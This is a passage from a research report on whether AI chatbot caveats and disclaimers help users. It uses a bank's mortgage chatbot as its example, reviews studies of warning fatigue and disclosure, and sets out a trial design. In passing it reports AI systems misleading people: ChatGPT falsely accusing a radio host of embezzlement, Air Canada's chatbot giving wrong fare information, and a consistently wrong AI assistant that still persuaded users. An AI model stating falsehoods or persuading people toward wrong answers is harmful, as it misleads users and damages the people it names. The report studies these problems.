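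1. Before it recommends anything, the chatbot asks the buyer to write down two things that might change in the next five years.
2. It gives its recommendation and names up to three facts that would reverse it, such as a move within two years.
3. The buyer marks each fact as true, false or unknown.
4. If a fact is true, the chatbot changes its advice. If one is unknown, it tells the buyer whom to ask.

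This procedure combines ideas from separate experiments, so the bank would have to test it as a whole. The third step is the most likely to fail, because a buyer in a hurry can mark everything as false without reading it. The bank could compare those marks with what buyers wrote in the first step. If a buyer mentioned a job in Leeds and then marks a move as false, the chatbot should ask about it before the buyer signs.

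## How often to show a failure analysis

A first-time buyer may take out one mortgage in ten years, so the chatbot's caveats will be new to them. One of the bank's mortgage advisers might use the same chatbot for 40 customers a week and see "This assumes the customer keeps the loan for five years" under most of its answers. By the end of the year, the adviser may no longer act on it. There are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

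- Habituation is a weakening response to a warning as it is repeated. The adviser has seen the sentence so often that it no longer registers. The bank could change how the caveat looks or show it less often.
- False alarms teach people that a warning is usually irrelevant. The adviser looked into the first 50 caveats and only two of them mattered. The bank needs to place its caveats better, and a new colour won't help for long.
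- A warning can also demand too much work. The adviser believes the caveat, but looking up the exit charge takes ten minutes and three customers are waiting. The bank could print the charge next to the caveat, or limit each answer to one caveat.

An adviser who ignores caveats after 48 false alarms may be making a sensible choice, or may have stopped noticing them. Counting ignored caveats isn't enough to tell which.

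### Three weeks of security warnings

The best evidence of habituation comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while they looked at pictures of computer warnings. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in the brain areas that process images. The average number of points people's eyes rested on in each picture also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red or moving.

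People may look less at a familiar warning simply because they know what it says. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card.

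| Design of the warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. About 63% of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, and the apps that seemed risky were safe, so students could have learned that the warnings didn't matter. But this was equally true for both groups, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that a fixed design makes people less responsive.

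The permissions varied from app to app in both groups, so the students with the fixed design saw new content in a box that always looked the same. A chatbot's specific caveats could likewise become less effective if they always appear in the same grey paragraph at the end of an answer.

### False alarms in web browsers

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to ordinary users in May and June 2013. Nearly all of the warnings about sites that spread harmful software or steal passwords were correct, and users clicked through only 9% to 23% of them.

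The browsers also warned users when they couldn't confirm a website's identity. This can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site badly. Users clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Users thus ignored warnings more often when more of them were false alarms, but that can't easily explain why they ignored the same kind of warning twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox. Bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered, by default, which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so even a warning with many false alarms can be improved.

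False alarms may also affect how people use an AI's expressions of doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, and this made them less willing to base decisions on it.

### Alerts in clinics and hospitals

Medical software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

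A doctor can override an alert, prescribe the drug, and still follow the alert's advice. The most common reason the Saudi doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some may have clicked the most convenient reason, but others presumably did follow the advice. An override rate also doesn't measure how many overrides were mistakes.

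Ancker and colleagues tried to separate habituation from overload. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would therefore accept about 14% with one more per visit and 10% with two more. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and each five-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the problem seems to be the number of reminders per visit rather than a busy schedule.

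The researchers found no sign of habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was about flu vaccines for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are few, and clinicians who see thousands of alerts a year may already be habituated when a new one is introduced. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

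Removing irrelevant alerts helps, though perhaps not much. After one hospital did so, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. An influential review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

Clinicians have kept accepting other alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down the drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant change. There were only 2,361 alerts, and each depended on a fact about the particular patient. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts if the patient had a record of taking such drugs before, and about 96% if not. They seem to have kept judging whether each alert was useful.

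The response an alert requires also makes a large difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital flagged in 2024.

| Type of alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
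| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the software blocked prescriptions at the mandatory level and the levels may have covered different problems. Still, the hospital's 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions. A caveat at the end of a chatbot's answer is similar to these reminders, since the user can continue without responding to it.

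### Labels on nearly everything

A caveat under every chatbot answer can't help users tell which answers are less reliable. Warnings under California's Proposition 65 have the same weakness. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business can be sued for leaving out a required warning but risks much less by adding an unnecessary one, so warnings have spread to hotels, car parks and furniture. If nearly every car park has the sign, drivers can't use it to choose a safer one, even if they read it every time.

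Frequent labels can still change behaviour. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Noel Brewer and colleagues put warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers whose packs pictured the harm smoking does, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. The smokers would have seen the pictures many times. But cigarettes harm nearly everyone who smokes them, so few of these warnings are false alarms.

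Labels can also lead companies to improve their products, even if readers don't change their behavior. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues, found that labelling reduced energy intake by about 7%, and that manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. An AI company might similarly improve an answer to avoid printing an embarrassing caveat under it.

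### Every answer or the riskiest tenth

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives an adviser 100 answers, and 20 of them are wrong. The bank can put a caveat on every answer, or only on the ten that the chatbot rates as most likely to be wrong. Assume the ratings are fairly good, so six of those ten are wrong, and that the adviser reads 15% of the caveats when every answer has one and 70% when only ten do.

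| Per 100 answers | Caveat on every answer | Caveat on the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats shown | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers with a caveat | 20 | 6 |
| Caveats read | 15 | 7 |
| Caveats read on wrong answers | 3 | 4.2 |
| Caveats read on right answers | 12 | 2.8 |

When caveats are rare, the adviser reads fewer than half as many but is still warned about more of the errors. More of the caveats are also worth reading, because 60% of them are on wrong answers, compared with 20% when caveats are common.

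The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the adviser read more than 21% of the constant caveats, constant caveats would flag more errors than rare ones. If the chatbot's rating were no better than chance, only two of the ten answers it rated riskiest would be wrong, and the adviser would read a caveat on 1.4 wrong answers instead of 4.2. The bank should therefore check the rating's accuracy before removing any caveats.

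Rare caveats also leave 14 wrong answers unmarked, and the adviser may take the lack of a caveat as a sign that an answer is safe. The advantage of rare caveats in this example is only 1.2 errors, so it would disappear if false reassurance made the adviser miss two errors they would otherwise have caught.

The reading rates of 15% and 70% do not come from any experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason found that constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, which is consistent with a difference in this direction but does not show how large it is.

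### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A chatbot can also give less advice, so that people have less text to evaluate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer.

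One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

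Withholding advice raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among people who considered themselves financially skilled. Among the others, acceptance fell by 5.3 points, not a significant change, but the difference between the two effects was significant. Weighted by group size, the effects almost exactly cancel, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that withholding advice did nothing.

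Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the experts' acceptance rate from falling rather than raised it. On questions that experts had first answered wrongly, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session among those who always received advice, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. Among experts who sometimes received no advice, it rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%.

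Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people tire when they constantly have to weigh advice against their own opinion. Experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice than when it always gave it (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 points of the rise in acceptance.

Participants had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but it stayed silent at random. Its advice was always sound, so the experiment can show that people accepted more good advice, but not whether they would have accepted more bad advice. When the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended to the other a good option that was sometimes no better than the one they had already chosen. Part of the benefit may have come from sparing experts this unnecessary advice.

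The bank's advisers probably resemble the self-perceived experts more than its first-time buyers do. If caveats tire people the way advice seems to, the bank could show advisers fewer caveats than it shows buyers. This is a guess, because leaving out a caveat is different from leaving out advice, and the whole experiment took about 15 minutes.

### A week of caveats in everyday use

The closest study of repeated AI caveats is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension in which a second AI model checked every answer for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. In the first week, the extension recorded the problems but did not show them to users. In the second week, it flagged 43.9% of the answers, and users could click a flag to read an explanation.

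People asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of answers with visible flags and 8.7% of answers with hidden flags, a difference that was not significant. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. Some people may have checked answers elsewhere, which the extension couldn't record.

The flags were still popular. Of the 45 users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, and 33 thought the number of flags was about right. They rated as helpful about 80% of the flags for overconfidence or for relying on AI for health or legal advice, but only 42% of those for the chatbot presenting itself as human.

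Some users also felt reassured when the second model found no problem. The extension then displayed "No issues detected", and one participant wrote that this "makes me trust the information more". During the week with visible flags, people reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often than before. Everyone had the week with hidden flags first, so this may reflect a change in what they were using the chatbot for, but it is also consistent with people leaving some of the checking to the extension.

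One week is too short to show whether people would start ignoring the flags. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating at least 25 flags, which gave them an unusual reason to pay attention. Elangovan and colleagues call for longer studies of what happens after the novelty wears off.

No study seems to have followed people who saw AI caveats for months while recording which answers were wrong, or to have varied how often the caveats appeared over such a period. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, raises the possibility that people stop noticing repeated AI disclaimers. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people may see a chatbot's occasional refusal to answer as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence, but researchers have paid little attention to how often refusals occur.

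Longer studies are feasible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they used AI models that did or didn't try to build a relationship with them. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 percentage points more engaging, but that appeal declined over the month. A one-session test of caveats could likewise miss changes in how people respond to them over time.

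## When a disclosure serves the adviser more than the advised

The bank might keep the chatbot's caveats even if its mortgage advisers stopped reading them, because a written warning can still help the bank answer a complaint. Medicine and finance have long relied on statements of risk that both inform the reader and protect the writer, and research in these fields shows what can happen when the two purposes conflict.

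### Consent forms

Before people join a medical study, researchers have to explain its risks, usually in a written consent form. Many people sign the form without understanding it. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of research from 1961 to 2006, which found that only 50% of patients and research participants adequately understood the risks of a study and 44% understood that they could withdraw.

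Consent forms are often long and hard to read. *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* examined 21 approved forms, which averaged 18 pages. Text about participants' rights made up 44% of the words and scored 25 on a 100-point scale of reading ease, compared with 41 for the description of the study. So the part of the form closest to a generic disclaimer was also the hardest to read. Short forms can be difficult too. About two-thirds of the 266 Tanzanian forms in *Readability of health research informed consent forms* had three pages or fewer, but 89% of the 266 required more than an eighth-grade reading level.

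In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine they were considering joining a stroke-prevention study. Each person read one of three consent forms and then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

| Form | Words | School grade level | Questions right | Found it too long |
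|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 39.8% |
| Rewritten, 14 pages | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 12.1% |
| Rewritten, 3 pages | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 16.1% |

The 14-page form did significantly better than both others, and the three-page form did not do significantly better than the original. The rewritten forms were shorter and also had tables, timelines and simpler words, so the trial can't show which change helped. But the three-page form was the easiest to read, so its lower score suggests it left out too much.

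At least 93% of readers in every group felt well informed or very well informed, even in the group that got a third of the questions wrong. A company that asks users whether its caveats keep them informed could get the same reassuring answer. Willingness to join the study didn't differ significantly between the forms, so the gain in understanding had no clear effect on people's decisions.

Simpler forms don't always improve understanding. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, the largest randomised study of consent forms at the time, found that understanding did not vary with the form's length or complexity. Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all from randomised trials published by 2010. On average, revised forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations and longer discussions by 0.53. Videos and computer presentations had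 no significant effect. Yet only 41% of the individual revised forms produced a significant improvement, so a few very large gains may account for much of the average.

Some of the larger gains in the review came from talking to people or checking what they had understood. Cancer patients who also spoke to a nurse by telephone scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who did not. Older volunteers who repeated a quiz up to three times, until they had corrected their mistakes, scored 89% rather than 69%, though repeating a quiz also teaches people to pass it. In two small tests, staff asked questions while explaining the form, and scores were about ten points higher, but the gains were not statistically significant. A chatbot could check a buyer's understanding in the same way by asking what leaving the fixed rate after two years would cost and correcting a wrong answer.

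Emanuel and colleagues say better forms have been adopted slowly partly because sponsors, study sites and ethics boards worry too much about legal protection. Boards commonly insist on standard passages, which average 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level. Nobody has tested these passages for clarity. Each one may protect an institution, but it gives the participant more to read.

### The case against mandated disclosure

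The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem extends far beyond medicine. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they examine laws that require disclosures to borrowers, consumers, patients and criminal suspects, among others. They argue that these laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm those they are meant to help. In a summary of their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, published under the same title, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

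Their explanation is partly political. A lawmaker can respond to a scandal by requiring a disclosure, which is easier than restricting what companies do. They also argue that disclosures accumulate. Each may be reasonable, but nobody can read them all. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb describes its portrait of a person who tries to read them all, and who has to pause the television for the small print in an advertisement before a laborious breakfast.

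In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue that policymakers should decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. In the mortgage example, this would probably mean that the bank lowers the exit charge, or stops recommending the fixed rate to people who may move, rather than adding another sentence about the charge.

One reply to the two scholars, in The Regulatory Review, agrees that disclosure usually fails under current conditions, but attributes the failure to weak regulation, which lets companies use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. Another reply in the same publication says that the scholars overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. *Disclosure as Distribution* questions whether "failure" is the right word, since that depends on what a disclosure is supposed to achieve.

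The case against disclosure is weaker if a disclosure can succeed without changing the reader's behaviour. When food labels led manufacturers to cut trans fat, even shoppers who never read a label benefited. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reports that advisers may likewise avoid conflicts of interest if they know in advance that they will have to disclose them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is most convincing for disclosures that companies can add without changing anything else, and a sentence under a chatbot's answer is among the easiest of these to add.

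### When disclosure makes the advice worse

An adviser has a conflict of interest if they gain from advice that may be bad for the client. Regulators often require advisers to disclose these conflicts so that clients can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. They earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. Some of these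 conflicted advisers' suggestions came with a note disclosing that incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted them by about $6.02 instead of $3.35, but the extra $2.67 did not cancel the increase. Their average estimate came close to the true average only because people tended to undervalue the jars. With disclosure, individual estimates were further from the true values, and estimators earned $1.25 per round rather than $1.59, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

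Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing.

Later results are mixed. In a follow-up with 261 people, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), conflicted advisers suggested prices for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Their suggestions averaged about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. When Sunita Sah repeated the study, advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure, but she found little or no evidence that recipients became less accurate or discounted the advice more. When Sah pooled the two studies, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

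Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments that favor disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending an earlier finding, but the objection is fair because real clients rarely know that an adviser is lying.

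The effect of disclosure may also depend on the adviser's profession. In Sah's studies of working advisers, disclosure improved advice where professional norms put the client first and made it worse where the norms favoured profit.

A more precise warning may not be enough to help the recipient. In another experiment in the dissertation, Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low, such as a US population of 422 million when the true figure was 281 million. Some students read that the source wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the source might want to influence them, or that the number was random. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference. Even the more specific warnings gave only the direction of the error, so students still had to guess how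 far to adjust. In the 2011 paper, showing people unbiased advice beside the biased advice was a more useful remedy.

### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also affect people who know that the advice is bad. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments in which one person advised a stranger on which of two lotteries to enter. The first experiment offered lottery A, which 98% of people had preferred in an earlier test, and lottery B. Most advisers received a prize only if the stranger chose B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this incentive on the advice form, and the stranger then chose in front of them.

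Among people with a conflicted adviser, 42% chose the worse lottery without disclosure and 76% chose it with disclosure. Those who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt more uncomfortable turning it down and more pressure to help the adviser. They seem to have taken "I get a prize if you choose B" as a request for a favour. Larger prizes did not remove the effect.

Other experiments in the series changed who disclosed the conflict and where people made their choice. The figures below are for people whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

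| How people learned of the conflict or made their choice | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| The adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| A third party disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| A third party disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 47% |
| The adviser disclosed it, and people chose in front of the adviser | 88% |
| The same people, after reconsidering alone | 50% |

Trust was about equally low no matter who disclosed the conflict, so the differences seem to come from social pressure. Choosing in private reduced that pressure but did not eliminate it. When people made their only choice after the adviser had left, 59% followed the bad advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% if the adviser had not.

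Giving up a chocolate bar to avoid an awkward moment is a small sacrifice. Sah found a similar pattern on a ferry, where passengers chose between $5 and a lottery worth less on average. Without a recommendation, 8% of passengers chose the lottery, compared with 20% when a man recommended it and 42% when he added that he would earn a bonus.

Elsewhere, disclosure has increased trust. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% of the men chose it, compared with 65% when the surgeon didn't. The men seem to have taken the admission as a sign of expertise. In experiments with a sponsored blog post, a disclosure made readers more likely to take the blogger's advice, but asking them to write down their thoughts about the disclosure weakened this effect.

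Disclosure can also have no visible effect. The Cleveland Clinic sent patients a letter about their doctor's financial ties to industry before an appointment. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% knew about the ties afterwards, but the letter didn't significantly change trust or the rate of missed appointments. Finding another doctor is difficult for someone who is ill, so many patients may have had no practical way to use the information.

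### What carries over to AI caveats

The pressure to please an adviser probably matters least, because a chatbot earns no bonus and most people read its advice alone. The pressure could return if one of the bank's mortgage advisers shows the customer the chatbot's recommendation in person and mentions a commission.

Moral licensing also seems to depend on being watched. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total. After correcting for publication bias, it found a moderate licensing effect when other people were watching and none when nobody was. This suggests that licensing has more to do with concern for reputation than with private guilt. A chatbot probably has neither, but the people who build it do. They might tolerate a known error because the screen already tells users to check the answer.

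The effect of apparent candour could easily carry over to chatbots, because it needs only a text and a reader. A chatbot that lists three risks may seem more expert, much as the surgeon did, and an answer can be more persuasive when it raises objections and then dismisses them. Users may have little to correct that impression. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When people didn't learn the right answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Jones and colleagues didn't test caveats, but a mortgage buyer also gets little feedback and may take years to discover a mistake.

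Shifted responsibility carries over most directly, because it benefits the company even if the caveat has no effect on the reader. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. But in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have had to check one part of the site against another.

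The two cases involved different areas of law, defamation in Georgia and negligent misrepresentation in Canada, so they don't settle whether a disclaimer would protect the bank. But the Georgia ruling gives companies a reason to keep warnings even if they don't help users decide.

### Four signs of ritual hedging

A company's motives are hard to observe, but its caveats are not. Consider this example:

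> This is general information and not financial advice. Individual circumstances vary, so please consult a professional.

It has four features that suggest ritual hedging, and the bank can check for each of them.

- **The same wording appears everywhere.** The bank can use the shuffle check from its audit. If the caveats fit other answers as well as their own, they contain nothing particular to any answer.
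- **The caveat names no claim.** A reader should be able to underline the sentence in the answer that may be wrong. "Individual circumstances vary" could refer to any of them.
- **There is no useful action to take.** "Consult a professional" doesn't tell the buyer what to ask. Even experts may not know how to use a bare disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly showed reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflicts of interest, in a trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. According to Lab Manager's *Study*, this did not change their recommendations, and John pointed out that reviewers had no guidance on how to correct for a conflict.
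- **Nothing in the caveat could change the recommendation.** The bank can submit the same case again with the caveat's condition stated as a fact. If the chatbot warns that the fixed rate may not suit people who move, it should reconsider when the buyer writes, "I will move in two years." If it gives the same advice and the same warning, the caveat has no connection to the reasoning.

A better caveat would be "If you may sell within two years, ask the bank what it charges for leaving early. If the charge is about $9,000, take the variable rate." The buyer then knows the assumption behind the advice, what to ask the bank, and which answer would reverse the advice.

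One sign alone is weak evidence. For example, a warning about exit charges may need the same wording in every fixed-rate recommendation, because the same charge applies to all of them. A caveat can pass all four checks and still be false, so the bank would also need to audit its accuracy. If the bank's lawyers want a general notice, the bank can show it once when a customer opens the chatbot, without counting it as a safeguard against bad advice.

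## How to run a trial of failure analyses

To find out whether the chatbot's failure analyses improve buyers' decisions, the bank needs a trial that randomly assigns what each participant sees. Participants should be people who expect to need a mortgage soon. They should make decisions for customers described in realistic files rather than for themselves, because some will read deliberately mismatched warnings.

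### Six versions of one answer

Everyone sees the same recommendations. The six groups, or arms, differ only in what comes with them.

| Group | What comes with the recommendation | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Nothing | People would have decided the same way without the text |
| Generic disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Any reminder to be careful would do |
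| Own failure analysis | The model's account of how this answer could be wrong | (the version on trial) |
| Swapped failure analysis | The model's account of how a different answer could be wrong | Any plausible list of risks would do |
| Neutral text | A passage of the same length on how mortgages work | People only needed more to read, or more time |
| User-written analysis | A request for two reasons the advice could be wrong | People would do as well by thinking of their own reasons |

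The swapped text should come from a similar question, as in the shuffle check, or people will notice that it doesn't fit.

The trial includes the neutral text because length alone can affect people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

But even empty text may do harm. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, one group read explanations with useful information, a second read explanations that contained nothing new, and a third read none. On a later test, the group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, but its errors were not significantly smaller than those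 of the group with none (p = 0.07). The empty explanations seem to have done slight harm compared with no explanations, though that difference was well within chance. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. The bank therefore needs to compare failure analyses with both the neutral text and the answer alone, because an analysis that beats neutral text might still be no better than no analysis.

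The user-written group's results are the hardest to interpret because its members do more work and their reasons will differ from the model's. A seventh group could read reasons written by other participants, which would separate the effect of writing the reasons from the effect of their content. Some participants may also quit if they have to write, as may have happened in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, so the bank should decide in advance how to count unfinished files.

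### Realistic errors and a chance to catch them

The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the chatbot made by itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that many studies use simulated AI systems, which limits what they can show about real ones. Other researchers insert errors into a real model's output. In one trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked on six invented cases, and those who received ChatGPT suggestions with serious inserted errors reasoned significantly worse.

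A trial that inserts errors into the advice shows that bad advice can mislead doctors, but it would make a failure analysis look better than it is, because models find inserted errors more easily than their own. So the bank's trial has to include mistakes that the chatbot would repeat in its failure analysis.

The rate of errors should also be realistic. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) managed both in an experiment on used cars, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked GPT-5.1 whether the prices in real advertisements were reasonable, had three car experts judge the same prices, and chose 64 advertisements so that the model was right on 75% of them. Each participant saw 16. The bank could build a similar pool from its audit, with 60 wrong answers and 240 right ones, and give each participant 4 wrong and 16 right.

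A large pool of wrong answers matters because a failure analysis might expose mistakes about exit charges but miss mistakes about tax. If everyone saw the same four, the result might hold only for those four.

Participants should choose a loan before they see the advice and again afterwards. The bank can then count how often they switched from a wrong choice to follow correct advice, and how often they kept a correct choice despite wrong advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did for people who disagreed with an AI. But choosing alone first is itself a forcing function, so participants may be more careful than real customers. The bank could let a small random share of participants skip the first choice to measure this effect.

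Each file also needs a right answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students choose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. The students then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always favoured the other diagnosis. They switched 15.9% of the time with a warning and 15.3% without one. But the researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halves the odds of switching or that it doubles them.

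Four more features would bring the trial closer to a real purchase:

- **Stakes.** *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) paid people for correct decisions so that they had something to lose. The bank could give each participant a $40 bonus and deduct $6 for each bad loan they accept and $1 for each good loan they turn down, the same ratio as in the mortgage example. Accepting everything would lose $24 and rejecting everything $16, so it pays to look for the errors.
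- **A way to check.** The bank's list of charges should be one click away, and the software should record who opens it.
- **Time.** A failure analysis that takes three minutes to read has to be worth three minutes.
- **Several sessions.** Participants could review five files a week for four weeks, one of them with wrong advice. A trial for the bank's own advisers should last longer, since they would see the text every day.

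### Whether to tell people the right answers

Jones and colleagues tested whether people rely on an assistant more sensibly if they learn the right answers as they go. In one of their four experiments, 420 American students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. About half then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The rest saw only a one-line hint.

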